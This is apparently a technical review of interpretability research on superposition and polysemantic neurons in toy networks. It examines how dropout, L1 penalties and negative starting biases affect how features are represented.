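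Pona's result for dense inputs remains puzzling because m/‖W‖² was lower with dropout than without it. Pona suspected that the measure works poorly for features with intermediate norms. Weak features add to ‖W‖², but with rescaled dropout the shrinkage should outweigh them. For equally important dense features, a linear calculation gives m/‖W‖² = 1/(1 − p), or 1.67 at p = 0.4, against 1 without dropout. Without rescaling, both values would be 1, so a little extra weight in the dropout model would make its value the lower one. The dense result therefore suggests that the experiments may not have rescaled the surviving neurons. If so, the rise in m/‖W‖² for sparse features would reflect a real loss of superposition rather than smaller norms. Retraining the model with and without rescaling and reporting r or capacity alongside the norms would settle the question.

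## Dropout in a network that computes parities: fewer features, each spread over more neurons

Two studies of dropout in networks other than the toy autoencoder, which only has to reproduce its input, reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argued that dropout makes a network spread information over several neurons, which makes the neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues measured fewer features in networks trained to compute parities as the dropout rate increased.

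### Why redundant information survives dropout

Marshall and Kirchner treat a layer as a noisy communication channel. Its channel capacity C is the most information its activations can carry (this is unrelated to the capacity of a feature). Dropout at rate p erases a fraction p of the neurons. If the layer is full and stores nothing twice, each dropout layer destroys a fraction p of whatever reaches it. After L dropout layers, the amount left is about

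C(1 − p)^L

A redundant code carries less to begin with, but the next layer can work out what the erased neurons held from the ones that survived, and then pass on a complete version. The network pays for the redundancy once, however many dropout layers it has:

C(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ten dropout layers, 11% of the original capacity is left without redundancy and 80% with it.

The proof covers a single layer of independent neurons, with dropout acting on each one separately. Carrying the same amount of information through many layers also requires each layer to repair the damage from dropout before the next, and the theorem doesn't show that a network can learn to do this. The proof also reserves the value zero for erased neurons. In a ReLU network, inactive neurons also output zero, so the next layer often can't distinguish them from erased ones.

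Narrow layers have a further problem, because the fraction of neurons that survive dropout varies more. At p = 0.5, a layer of 16 neurons keeps 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A layer of 128 keeps 64, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. If a code has to work even when the number of survivors is two standard deviations below average, it has to work with only 25% of the neurons in the narrow layer, compared with 41% in the wide one.

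Marshall and Kirchner found signs of redundancy in trained networks. In a very deep network trained to preserve information under dropout, information about the input did not decay exponentially from layer to layer. In an image autoencoder, more dropout made the variation in activations fall off faster from one main direction to the next, so a few directions accounted for more of it, as one would expect if many neurons carried the same information.

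Neither result shows that individual neurons became more polysemantic. Rotating the activations mixes the neurons without changing the variation along the main directions, so this measurement can't distinguish neurons that respond to one feature from neurons that respond to several. Redundancy doesn't require polysemantic neurons either, since a network with enough neurons can represent each feature with several neurons that respond only to that feature. The table compares some ways to use 12 neurons.

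| Arrangement | Neurons per feature | Features per neuron | Features divided by neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 features, one neuron each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 features, each copied onto two neurons of its own | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 perpendicular features, each spread over four neurons | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 24 overlapping features, each spread over four neurons | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Only the last arrangement is superposition. Going from the first row to the third makes every neuron polysemantic and halves the number of features, so the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Marshall and Kirchner also describe superposition as fragile under dropout, so by their argument dropout should increase redundancy rather than superposition.

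### Copied neurons

As in the autoencoder, spreading a contribution evenly over c neurons divides the variance of its dropout noise by c, so dropout favours copying the contribution across more neurons as long as they are available. *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization* (2017) studied matrix factorization, which is closely related to training a linear network with one hidden layer, and similarly found that the penalty at a fixed dropout rate favours ever larger hidden layers.

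The copies also appear in nonlinear networks. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to fit a simple curve. Without dropout, the neurons' input weights stayed close to their random starting values. With dropout, the weights gathered around a few orientations, so groups of neurons responded to the input in nearly the same way. Training on batches of two examples, which is also noisy, didn't have this effect.

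In a second experiment, the target was a network with a single hidden neuron, and the neurons trained with dropout ended up with only two orientations. Zhang and Xu also found that dropout tended to lower the number of distinct orientations in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. However, in preliminary experiments with small ReLU networks, *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks* (2026) found only partial alignment at dropout rates of 0.5 and 0.7.

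Copies compete with features for neurons. For linear networks, Mianjy and colleagues worked out exactly which components of the target survive dropout. Suppose the network has to learn eleven equally strong components and a weaker twelfth. Their theorem implies that the best solution includes the twelfth only if its strength, relative to the others, is above

11q/(m + 11q)

where m is the number of hidden neurons and, as before, q = p/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the twelfth component must be at least 41% as strong as the others when m = 16, but only 8% as strong when m = 128. In this linear case, then, dropout removes weak components, and removes more of them from narrow networks.

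### Fewer features in parity networks

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Bereska and colleagues gave each network three parity tasks of four bits each. An input contained all 12 bits, plus three numbers indicating which task to solve. If that task's four bits were 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct answer was 1, whatever the other eight bits were.

The networks had one hidden layer of 16 to 128 ReLU neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For each setting, Bereska and colleagues trained networks from five random seeds, then trained three SAEs on each network's hidden activations. They estimated the number of effective features from the SAE activations.

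The number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%, as the dropout rate rose. The drop was sharp in the narrow networks and weaker in the wide ones.

Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout spreads each feature over several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features, so the network stops representing the less essential ones. This would reconcile their result with the coding argument. They inferred this spreading, because they didn't measure how many neurons each feature used.

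The SAEs would allow a direct check. If d_j is the entry of a learned direction for neuron j, then

(Σ_j d_j²)² / Σ_j d_j⁴

equals 1 for a direction on one neuron and c for a direction spread evenly over c neurons. If the explanation is right, this number should rise with dropout as the number of effective features falls.

The effect of width fits the explanation, and a network built by hand gives an idea of how much room there was. If s is the number of 1s among the four selected bits, their parity is

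ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − 2ReLU(s − 3)

This takes four neurons per task, and the task selector can also keep each neuron at zero when another task is selected. Twelve neurons are enough for all three tasks. A hidden layer of 16 has only four left over for copies, while a layer of 128 has room for ten copies of all twelve. Trained networks may not use this solution, but other solutions probably leave a similar difference in spare neurons.

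The hand-built network also suggests that some of the wide networks had no superposition even without dropout. A network with 128 neurons may need far fewer than 128 effective features to compute three parities. If so, dropout lowered its feature count without lowering superposition.

### How well the measure works

Bereska and colleagues validated the measure on 100 toy autoencoders with known features. Each autoencoder represented 20 features of decreasing importance with five neurons, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. They calculated reference values from the autoencoders' weights and trained an SAE with 40 directions on each autoencoder's activations. The correlation of 0.94 mentioned earlier is between the reference values and those obtained with the SAEs. An alternative measure based on the sum of squared weights worked just as well on the autoencoders' own weights, but on the SAE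 weights it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

This is good evidence that the measure ranks these models correctly. It is weaker evidence that the absolute numbers are right, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. The validation also varied feature sparsity but not dropout, so it doesn't show that the measure works equally well across dropout rates.

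The measure can miscount features. With a very strong L1 penalty of 10, the SAE suppresses real features, and an SAE with too few directions can't represent them all. With a very weak penalty of 0.01, the SAE splits single features into several pieces, and the count keeps growing as the SAE gets larger. In parity networks with 64 neurons, the count levelled off at the tested penalties of 0.1 and above. The dropout experiments used 0.1.

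The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that SAEs can also find interpretable features in activations that have no superposition. Showing superposition therefore requires comparing the number of features with the number of neurons, and this is the part of the argument that depends on absolute numbers.

### Lower accuracy and changed activations

Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so the networks with heavy dropout may have learned less. This is a serious possibility with parity, because knowing three of the four bits doesn't help predict the answer. A network that solves two of the three tasks and guesses on the third is right 83% of the time. If each task needs the same number of features, this network has a third fewer features than one that solves all three, even if it has not copied any features.

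In that case the features would really be missing, but because the network failed to learn the task rather than because it lacked room for them. Comparing networks with equal accuracy, much as Pona did for the autoencoder in *Superposition and Dropout*, would help separate these two causes. Bereska and colleagues describe no such control for the parity networks, which all trained for 300 passes through the data.

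Incomplete training can also bias the count in the opposite direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained toy autoencoders with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features still appeared to be in superposition because the models were undertrained. The direction of the error depends on the task, so it's hard to correct for without the equal-accuracy comparison.

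Another problem is that dropout may change the size of the activations, and the SAE's L1 penalty depends on that size. Suppose every activation is multiplied by a. The SAE can multiply its code by a too, and its loss becomes

a²‖h − ĥ‖² + λa Σ_k |z_k| = a²(‖h − ĥ‖² + (λ/a) Σ_k |z_k|)

Training on activations half as large (a = 1/2) is therefore the same as doubling the L1 penalty. A stronger penalty tends to leave fewer active directions, so the SAE's feature count could drop even if the network had only scaled down its activations.

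Dropout probably does make the activations smaller in these networks. Without dropout, a network that answers correctly can keep lowering its training loss by making its outputs larger. Dropout adds noise that grows with the outputs, and the loss is high for a confident wrong answer. Nobody knows how much of the measured drop this accounts for. Rescaling the activations of every network to the same average size before training the SAEs would remove the problem, but Bereska and colleagues don't describe doing this. Using identical SAE settings, as they recommend, isn't enough, because the same λ acts more strongly on smaller activations.

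Dropout could also change how a network computes parity. The hand-built solution above is very sensitive to missing neurons because it subtracts large numbers from each other. When the input contains four 1s, it computes 4 − 6 + 4 − 2, and losing any one of these terms gives a wrong answer. The variance of its dropout noise, averaged over all inputs, is 15q.

A safer solution has one neuron for each of the eight patterns with an odd number of 1s. At most one of these neurons is active at a time, and the average noise variance is only 0.5q. This takes 24 neurons for the three tasks, so it fits in a layer of 32 but not in a layer of 16. If wide networks switched to something like it under dropout, they would gain features, which would partly hide any loss from copying. This could be another reason they appeared less sensitive.

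### A training method whose effect reverses

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes designed to make it fail, gives some idea of how far results from one task generalize. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that interference between features makes networks vulnerable to such changes, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) confirmed that superposition is enough to create this vulnerability in synthetic settings. Adversarial training should therefore reduce superposition.

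Bereska and colleagues tested this in image classifiers. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features, to as much as double, when the networks had to distinguish only two classes, but reduced it by as much as 60% when there were ten. The effect also depended on width. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with eight hidden neurons lost features at every level of task difficulty, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. Some results don't fit this pattern, including cases where mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

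Their explanation is that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist the changes, while a network without spare capacity has to keep fewer, more robust features. In the dropout experiment, they varied the width but used the same three parity tasks throughout, so they didn't test whether dropout would still reduce the number of features on an easier or harder task.

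## An L1 penalty on activations when there are neurons to spare

A layer with at least as many neurons as features doesn't need superposition. The L1 penalty favours features that lie on a single neuron, but it doesn't ensure that each feature gets a neuron of its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* that some neurons still end up with two unrelated features. They called this incidental because it results from the random starting weights rather than from a shortage of neurons.

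### The loss and three forces on each feature

The model is the toy autoencoder with m ≥ n, no biases and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

The data are much simpler than in the earlier experiments. There are only n inputs, one for each feature, with that feature equal to 1 and all the others equal to 0. When feature i is active, the hidden activations are the entries of w_i, so the activation penalty is λ‖w_i‖₁, where ‖w_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. An L1 penalty on the weights would have the same effect, because every feature occurs equally often and always alone.

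The total loss is

Σ_i [ (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i·w_j)² + λ‖w_i‖₁ ]

All the weights start as independent Gaussian values of typical size 1/√m, so each feature begins with a norm of about 1, spread over the whole layer. Under gradient descent with very small steps, its direction then changes as

dw_i/dt = (1 − ‖w_i‖²) w_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i·w_j) w_j − λ sign(w_i)

where t is training time. (The first two terms should have a factor of 4. Lecomte and colleagues leave it out, which amounts to changing the units of t and λ.) They describe the three terms as forces:

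- *Feature benefit* lengthens w_i until its norm reaches 1.
- *Interference* pushes w_i away from any feature direction with which it has a positive overlap. Negative overlaps have no effect, because the output ReLU removes them.
- *Regularization* pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength λ, however large or small the weight is.

### Why one neuron ends up with the whole feature

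Consider a single feature and ignore interference. Feature benefit increases each weight in proportion to its size, while regularization reduces it by a constant amount. For the weight W_ki of feature i on neuron k, the two balance when

|W_ki| = θ = λ/(1 − ‖w_i‖²)

Weights larger than θ grow and smaller ones shrink to zero.

The threshold θ rises during training. The norm quickly settles near the value at which total growth equals total shrinkage, which is where 1 − ‖w_i‖² ≈ λ‖w_i‖₁/‖w_i‖². Substituting this into the formula for θ gives

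θ ≈ Σ_k W_ki² / Σ_k |W_ki|

The threshold θ is an average of the absolute weights in which large weights count for more, so some weights are always below it unless all the remaining ones are equal. With Gaussian starting weights, θ begins at about 1.25 standard deviations, and roughly 79% of the weights start to shrink immediately. As they disappear, θ rises, and weights that had been growing fall below it. This continues until one weight is left.

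The feature ends up on the neuron where it was strongest at the start. The gap between any two surviving weights grows at a rate of (1 − ‖w_i‖²) times its current size, so their order never changes. The penalty strength cancels out of the last formula for θ. It affects how long the process takes, but not which neuron keeps the feature.

To estimate the time, suppose that m′ weights of equal size remain and that the norm is close to 1. Each weight is then about 1/√m′, and ‖w_i‖₁ is about √m′. *Incidental polysemanticity* derives that ‖w_i‖₁ falls as 1/(λt), so m′ falls as 1/(λt)² and reaches 1 after a time of order 1/λ. The code for the accompanying simulation, *Numerical simulation of the sparsification of an encoding*, uses 100,000 neurons and λ = 10⁻⁵. Its formula for the number of surviving weights,

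m′ ≈ 1/(1/√m + λt)²

gives about 5,800 at t = 1,000, 94 at t = 10,000 and 1 at t = 100,000.

The penalty can also be strong enough to make the model lose a feature entirely. By direct calculation, a feature spread evenly over the layer's m neurons can keep its weights only if λ is below about 0.38/√m. Above that, all its weights shrink to zero. A feature already on a single neuron survives up to λ ≈ 0.38, so the risk is greatest at the start of training, when features are still spread over many neurons.

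### How two features come to share a neuron

Neurons compete in the same way for each feature, and the same neuron may win for two features. The result then depends on the signs of the two features' weights on that neuron.

If the signs are the same, the features have a positive overlap and interfere with each other. Feature i's weight on the neuron shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of feature j's weight, and vice versa. The smaller weight therefore shrinks faster relative to its size, and its feature usually has to be represented by another neuron. Lecomte and colleagues call this a malign collision.

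If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative and the ReLU removes it. Neither feature then exerts a force on the other, so both stay. This benign collision produces an antipodal pair on a single neuron, like the pairs in Pona's dropout experiment. A third feature can't join them, because it would have the same sign as one of the two.

On these data, the reconstruction error is the same whether features share neurons or have separate ones. The L1 penalty is also the same, because each feature has one weight of the same size either way. Models with and without shared neurons are therefore equally good solutions, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches.

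The argument assumes that interference matters only late in training, once each feature has few weights left. Lecomte and colleagues reason that early overlaps are weak when m is at least n, and that positive overlaps shrink exponentially. In the narrowest case, m = n, their calculation suggests that early interference is about as strong as feature benefit, but it should still fade well before the contest ends if λ is small. They say they have strong guarantees for the contest without interference, but can't yet predict how likely a feature's strongest neuron at the start is to remain the strongest when all three forces act.

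### The expected number of shared neurons

Two given features start out strongest on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs there are opposite half the time. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of benign collisions is

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

Lecomte and colleagues trained models with n = 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the n²/m trend, and the constant 1/4 was fairly accurate. Every weight ended at 0 or close to 1 or −1, as the analysis of a single feature predicts.

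The agreement at m = 256 is a little surprising, because the formula counts pairs of features rather than neurons. Three features that start on the same neuron can form two opposite-sign pairs but make only one neuron polysemantic. The last column below directly calculates how many neurons are the strongest starting neuron for at least one feature with a positive weight and at least one with a negative weight.

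| Neurons m | Expected shared neurons, n²/(4m) | Neurons with both signs at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 40 |
| 512 | 32 | 25 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 14 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3.9 |

Features displaced by malign collisions probably account for the difference. Each neuron has two places for features, one positive and one negative. If displaced features keep moving until all n = 256 features occupy different places, and every arrangement is equally likely, the expected number of shared neurons is n(n − 1)/(4m − 2). That is 63.9 at m = 256 and 4.0 at m = 4,096, almost exactly what the simple formula gives.

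At m = 256, about half of the features share neurons while about 64 neurons are empty. At m = 4,096, only about eight features share neurons, although more than 3,800 neurons are free. Widening the layer reduces sharing slowly. Reducing the expected number of shared neurons to one takes a layer of n²/4 neurons, which is 16,384 for 256 features and 25 million for 10,000.

A similar quadratic requirement appears in the theory of SAEs. For n features, a proof in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes at least n² SAE neurons, so that with high probability each feature starts with a different neuron that responds strongly to it and not to the others. This width is sufficient for the proof, but narrower SAEs may also succeed.

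Since the sharing is an accident of training, changing the training might be more efficient than widening the layer. Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training further. They hope that each copy will then represent one of the two features. In their toy model this should work about half the time, because each feature settles independently on the copy where the noise made it stronger, and the two features end up on different copies with probability 1/2. One would have to repeat the procedure for pairs that still share a neuron.

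### Shared neurons and superposition

The shared pairs don't fit neatly into the distinction between polysemantic neurons and superposition. The network represents no more features than it has dimensions, so it isn't in superposition in the usual sense. But the two directions in each pair overlap, so no rotation of the layer can give the two features separate neurons. Rotation can do this when neurons are polysemantic only because perpendicular feature directions don't line up with them.

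With a ReLU decoder, the pair counts as superposition under the two-part definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, because the directions overlap and the decoder recovers both features.

The measures of superposition also give different results. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, m/‖W‖² is about 16 dimensions per feature, which suggests ample room. Capacity, however, is a full dimension for most features and half a dimension for each paired feature. An average over the whole layer can therefore easily miss incidental sharing. An SAE might still separate the pairs, since it learns directions and the two features in a pair point in opposite directions.

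### Noise as a second cause

In the workshop version of their paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. As with the L1 penalty, the starting weights put two features on one neuron by chance, and training then strengthens the arrangement.

Whether noise pushes features onto single neurons should depend on the kind of noise. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron has the same distribution in every direction, so adding it to the linear hidden layer preserves the rotational symmetry and can't do this by itself.

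Noise that adds or subtracts a fixed amount σ on each neuron affects features on the neuron axes differently from features in other directions. If a feature of norm 1 lies on one neuron, the noise in its readout always has size σ. Spreading the feature evenly over c neurons leaves the variance unchanged, but the noise can occasionally reach σ√c. A negative overlap keeps a false signal below zero only if the noise is smaller than the overlap, so these rare large values can pass the ReLU when noise of size σ would not. This noise should therefore favour alignment with neurons, at least among features with negative overlaps.

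Bricken and colleagues (2023) also proposed noise as an alternative to the L1 penalty. They trained with Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions instead of the penalty, and argued that the need to handle noise is a major reason activations are sparse. This doesn't conflict with the symmetry argument, because their hidden neurons had ReLUs, which already treat the neuron axes differently from other directions.

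### Is the penalty needed?

A commenter under the original post raised two objections, and Lecomte replied to both. In the second, the commenter asked why the L1 penalty should be necessary for the result. Benign collisions don't increase the model's loss even without the penalty, so the commenter expected every neuron in a model without it to be highly polysemantic.

Lecomte agreed that every neuron would have a nonzero weight for every feature, but argued that without the penalty the hidden layer has no privileged basis, so one would learn little about the representation by counting features per neuron. Only the angles between feature directions would matter, and in the best solutions every angle is at least 90 degrees. The commenter accepted this.

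The L1 penalty makes most neurons monosemantic compared with the same model without a penalty, so it would be misleading to say that it makes neurons polysemantic. At m = n = 256, about 128 neurons end up with one feature each and 64 with two. A stronger penalty doesn't reduce the number with two in this model, because λ cancels out of the comparison. Strength did matter in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), where a weak L1 penalty gave more polysemantic solutions and a strong one hurt performance on the task.

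### What if features occur together?

The commenter also objected that no two features in the data ever occur on the same input, so training never penalizes the model for sharing a neuron that can't represent both at once. They predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if each feature were active independently with some reasonable probability, and would probably vanish if that probability were high and training were long enough.

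Lecomte conceded that the result depends on this assumption. He thought it was fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the winner-take-all contest to dominate most of the time. Both agreed that someone should test this by varying how often features co-occur.

Direct calculation supports the commenter's claim about which solution is best, but gives less support to the prediction that training will find it. Suppose each feature in a pair is independently active with probability p, always with value 1. On the fraction p² of inputs where both are active, their contributions to a shared neuron cancel, so the model outputs zero for both and has a squared error of 2. Separate neurons avoid this error but incur an L1 penalty of 2λ on those inputs, while a shared neuron incurs none because its activation is zero. Separate neurons therefore have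 a lower average loss, by about 2p²(1 − λ), for any λ below 1.

For one of the features on a shared neuron to move to an empty neuron, it must first develop a small weight ε there. The model uses this weight once to write the feature and once to read it, so the readout improves by only ε². This reduces the loss by an amount proportional to p²ε², while the penalty rises by λpε. The increase in the penalty is larger unless ε exceeds a threshold of order λ/p, which is about 0.1 when λ = 0.001 and p = 0.01.

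So once the contest has reduced all other weights to zero, the L1 penalty keeps gradient descent from separating the pair. Co-occurrence would have to act earlier, while both features still have weights on several neurons. A higher p lowers the barrier, which fits the commenter's condition that the features co-occur frequently. The calculation covers one isolated pair under noiseless gradient descent. With noise, a large random step could carry a weight over the barrier.

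The penalty creates a different problem for features that nearly always occur together, because it favours merging them. If two features always appear together, the model can put both on one neuron with weights of 1/√2. The activation is then √2, both outputs are exactly 1, and the penalty is 1.41λ instead of 2λ for two separate neurons. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) similarly traces polysemantic SAE neurons to features with a high probability of being active together, whether or not they are positively correlated. As features co-occur more, they might therefore share neurons with opposite signs less often and merge with the same sign more often.

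Nobody seems to have published the experiment that Lecomte and the commenter wanted. The closest is a small test by Stanley Ngugi in *Motivation*. It used eight features in three groups, with features in the same group active together 60% of the time, and networks with 12 neurons in every hidden layer. Ngugi trained the networks with an L1 or a squared penalty on the weights, then trained an SAE on each network and measured how much the SAE's learned directions overlapped, counting important features more heavily.

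In the main comparison, overlap was 17.9% lower with the squared penalty than with L1. Ngugi took this as support for the winner-take-all account, but the networks with the squared penalty also used GELU instead of ReLU. In the one pair of settings that differed only in the penalty, the overlap score fell from 9.11 to 8.35, about 8%. The baseline network's score had a standard deviation of 1.45 across ten random seeds. If the other settings varied as much, a difference of 0.76 could easily be due to chance.

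Ngugi also didn't vary how often features occurred together or count how many neurons carried two features. Overlap between SAE directions can't replace that count, because features can share neurons while their directions are still perpendicular.

The original result also depends on the hidden layer being linear, because a benign collision represents one feature with a positive activation and another with a negative one, which a hidden ReLU neuron can't do. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that a ReLU neuron might still carry two features that never occur in the same context, if the rest of the network can use the context to tell which one is present. It also notes that L1 penalties on activations are uncommon in modern networks, where activation functions and layer normalization (a step that rescales a layer's activations) are more likely to create a privileged basis. The count of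 n²/(4m) doesn't establish whether those produce the same winner-take-all contest.

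## An L1 penalty compared with a negative starting bias

The model of incidental polysemanticity had a linear hidden layer and a separate input for each feature. The networks that Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger trained a year earlier had neither. Their paper, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compared the L1 penalty with starting training from negative biases, which is another way to get monosemantic neurons. The penalty changes what training minimizes, while the starting biases only change which solution training reaches.

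### Recovering features from a mixture

The data had n = 512 features, each active with probability 1/64 and a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about eight were active at once. A fixed random matrix P squeezed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the original values from those:

h = ReLU(APx + b)

x′ = Bh

Training adjusts A, B and b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x′‖². The features overlap heavily in the input, but most of the networks have 1,024 hidden neurons, two for each feature.

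To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues switched on one feature at a time at full strength. If a_kj is the activation of neuron k when only feature j is active, the score is

r_k = max_j a_kj / (δ + Σ_j max(0, a_kj))

where δ = 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by zero for neurons that never fire. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two scores 0.5. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, and described the exact cutoff as arbitrary.

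The first networks differed only in learning rate, and all had starting biases near zero and no penalty. They all reached essentially the same loss, or a slightly lower one at higher learning rates, but they represented the features very differently. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Overfitting can't explain the difference, since every batch was newly generated.

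The researchers weakly believed that no path of equal loss connects these solutions, because they would have expected such a path to let the number of monosemantic neurons keep drifting after the loss levelled off. The number did keep rising when some features were much rarer than others, but they attributed this to the network still learning the rarest features.

### Why a monosemantic neuron needs a negative bias

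The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had moderately positive biases. Direct calculation shows why a monosemantic neuron needs a negative bias. A neuron has only 64 input weights, so weights alone can't prevent it from responding to the other 511 features. If its own feature gives it an input of 1 at full strength, each other feature typically gives it an input of about 0.12 in magnitude, even with the weights that minimize total interference. About half of these inputs are positive, so without a bias the neuron would respond to roughly 250 features. The largest of the 511 inputs is usually around 0.36, so a bias below about −0.36 keeps the neuron from firing when any other feature occurs alone. In one trained network, the monosemantic neurons began to fire when their own feature's value passed about 0.4.

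The calculation also shows a weakness of the score, which covers only features active on their own. When about eight features are active together, their combined interference has a standard deviation of about 0.19 and exceeds 0.4 on roughly 2% of inputs. The neuron's own feature takes it past the threshold on only about 1% of inputs. A neuron with a perfect score could therefore fire more often for mixtures of other features than for its own, although usually more weakly. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) instead measures the share of a neuron's activation energy that comes from the cluster of data in which it specializes, so weak responses still affect the score, but only slightly.

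Even the most monosemantic networks had some polysemantic neurons, about as many as there were input dimensions: 33 for 32 dimensions, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128. With 64 input dimensions, these neurons together computed a nearly linear function close to a projection onto those dimensions. Such a projection returns on average 64/512, or 12.5%, of a feature that occurs alone, which is consistent with the measured 9% to 16%. Jermyn and colleagues explain this function as a correction for faint signals. A monosemantic neuron outputs nothing below its threshold, but a faint signal still makes it slightly more likely that the feature is present, so the best estimate is a little above zero.

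Where a feature had two monosemantic neurons, each neuron bent the output at a different point. With one ReLU neuron, the network uses the single bend to filter out interference. With two, the output can stay at zero for weak signals, rise quickly for intermediate ones and then follow the true value closely.

### Starting below the threshold

Since monosemantic neurons end up with negative biases, the researchers tried starting all the biases near −1. By their estimate, a neuron's input at the start of training is typically about 1/8, the square root of the feature frequency, so at a bias of −1 no neuron fires. The output is then zero for every input, and small changes to the weights don't affect it, so the gradient is zero and training can't begin.

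A small weight decay, applied only to the biases, solves this by shrinking them towards zero until some neurons start to fire. From then on, the reconstruction loss also has a gradient, so ordinary training can proceed. The researchers switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would minimize the reconstruction loss alone.

The paper doesn't explain in detail why a negative starting bias produces monosemantic neurons. A plausible reason is that the bias gives each neuron a high threshold, so only the inputs that excite it most strongly can change its weights. Training then strengthens the neuron's response to whichever feature those inputs share, while most other features are still too weak to make it fire.

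A negative starting bias produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. Its value mattered little as long as it was below about minus the square root of the feature frequency. Between 30% and 50% of the neurons then became monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 per feature, and the number dropped quickly for starting biases closer to zero. Networks with GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, were more sensitive to the starting bias, with the most monosemantic neurons when it was close to −1 and fewer on either side.

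The result also depended on having enough neurons. Jermyn and colleagues compared networks of different widths with and without the negative start:

| Hidden neurons | Loss with a negative start, compared with a start near zero |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Indistinguishable |
| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Many neurons became monosemantic even when there were fewer neurons than features. The researchers say that this can happen without increasing the loss. That is consistent with the results for the narrowest networks, but not for those with 256 to 512 neurons. They tentatively suggested that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons for its task.

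### The L1 penalty on the same task

The comparison networks started with biases near zero and were trained with L1 penalties of various strengths on their hidden activations. More neurons stayed polysemantic when the penalty was too weak, and the network recovered the features less accurately when it was too strong. The best L1 network was about as monosemantic as one that started with negative biases, and its task loss was similar or slightly higher.

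This small difference in loss isn't strong evidence that the negative start is better. The researchers don't report how much the results vary between random seeds. The settings listed for this comparison also include a bias decay of 0.03. If the L1 networks had that decay too, it would have pulled their negative biases towards zero during the first half of training, which could have put them at a disadvantage.

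More importantly, the L1 penalty wasn't necessary. The unpenalized task already had good solutions with about one monosemantic neuron per feature, and a higher learning rate or a negative starting bias was enough to reach them. The task therefore doesn't require the polysemantic neurons that training at a low learning rate can produce in this decoder. Jermyn and colleagues describe the negative starting bias as exploiting the path that training takes, and the L1 penalty as changing the loss to favour sparser activations. They see no reason not to use both.

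The distinction is not sharp, because rescaling this network's weights can reduce the L1 penalty without changing the output. Halving A and b and doubling B halves every hidden activation, and therefore the penalty, but leaves the task loss unchanged. Repeating this makes the penalty arbitrarily small for any solution, monosemantic or polysemantic. With no limit on the size of B, the penalty therefore doesn't change which solutions are best in principle. It can only work because training doesn't carry this rescaling to its limit, so its effect also depends on the training path. The tied autoencoder can't be rescaled this way, because shrinking the weights that write a feature also shrinks the weights that read it. SAEs usually avoid the problem by fixing the length of each learned direction.

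The winner-take-all effect in *Incidental polysemanticity* doesn't directly apply here either. In that paper, the penalty could remove a feature's weights from all neurons but one, but here each input weight affects its neuron's response to all 512 features.

### When less decay gives more monosemantic neurons

In a harder version of the task, the network received a projection of the difference between two feature vectors and had to output the absolute value of each entry. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs at least two ReLU neurons. These networks had 2,048 neurons, twice that minimum. The score added each neuron's responses to the positive and negative versions of a feature, so a neuron that fires only for negative values could still count as monosemantic.

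On this task the more monosemantic networks had lower losses, but a starting bias of −1 no longer produced them reliably without a high learning rate or slower decay of the biases. The researchers attribute this to the task taking longer to learn, so that with fast decay the biases leave the useful range before the neurons have settled on features.

The effect of slower decay is easy to calculate before any neuron fires. If each step removes a fraction δ of the bias, moving from −b₁ to −b₂ takes about

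ln(b₁/b₂)/δ

steps. Cutting δ to a tenth gives the network ten times as long in any given range. The same thing happened in the original task when features were very rare. The network saw each one less often and learned more slowly, and slower decay again produced more monosemantic neurons.

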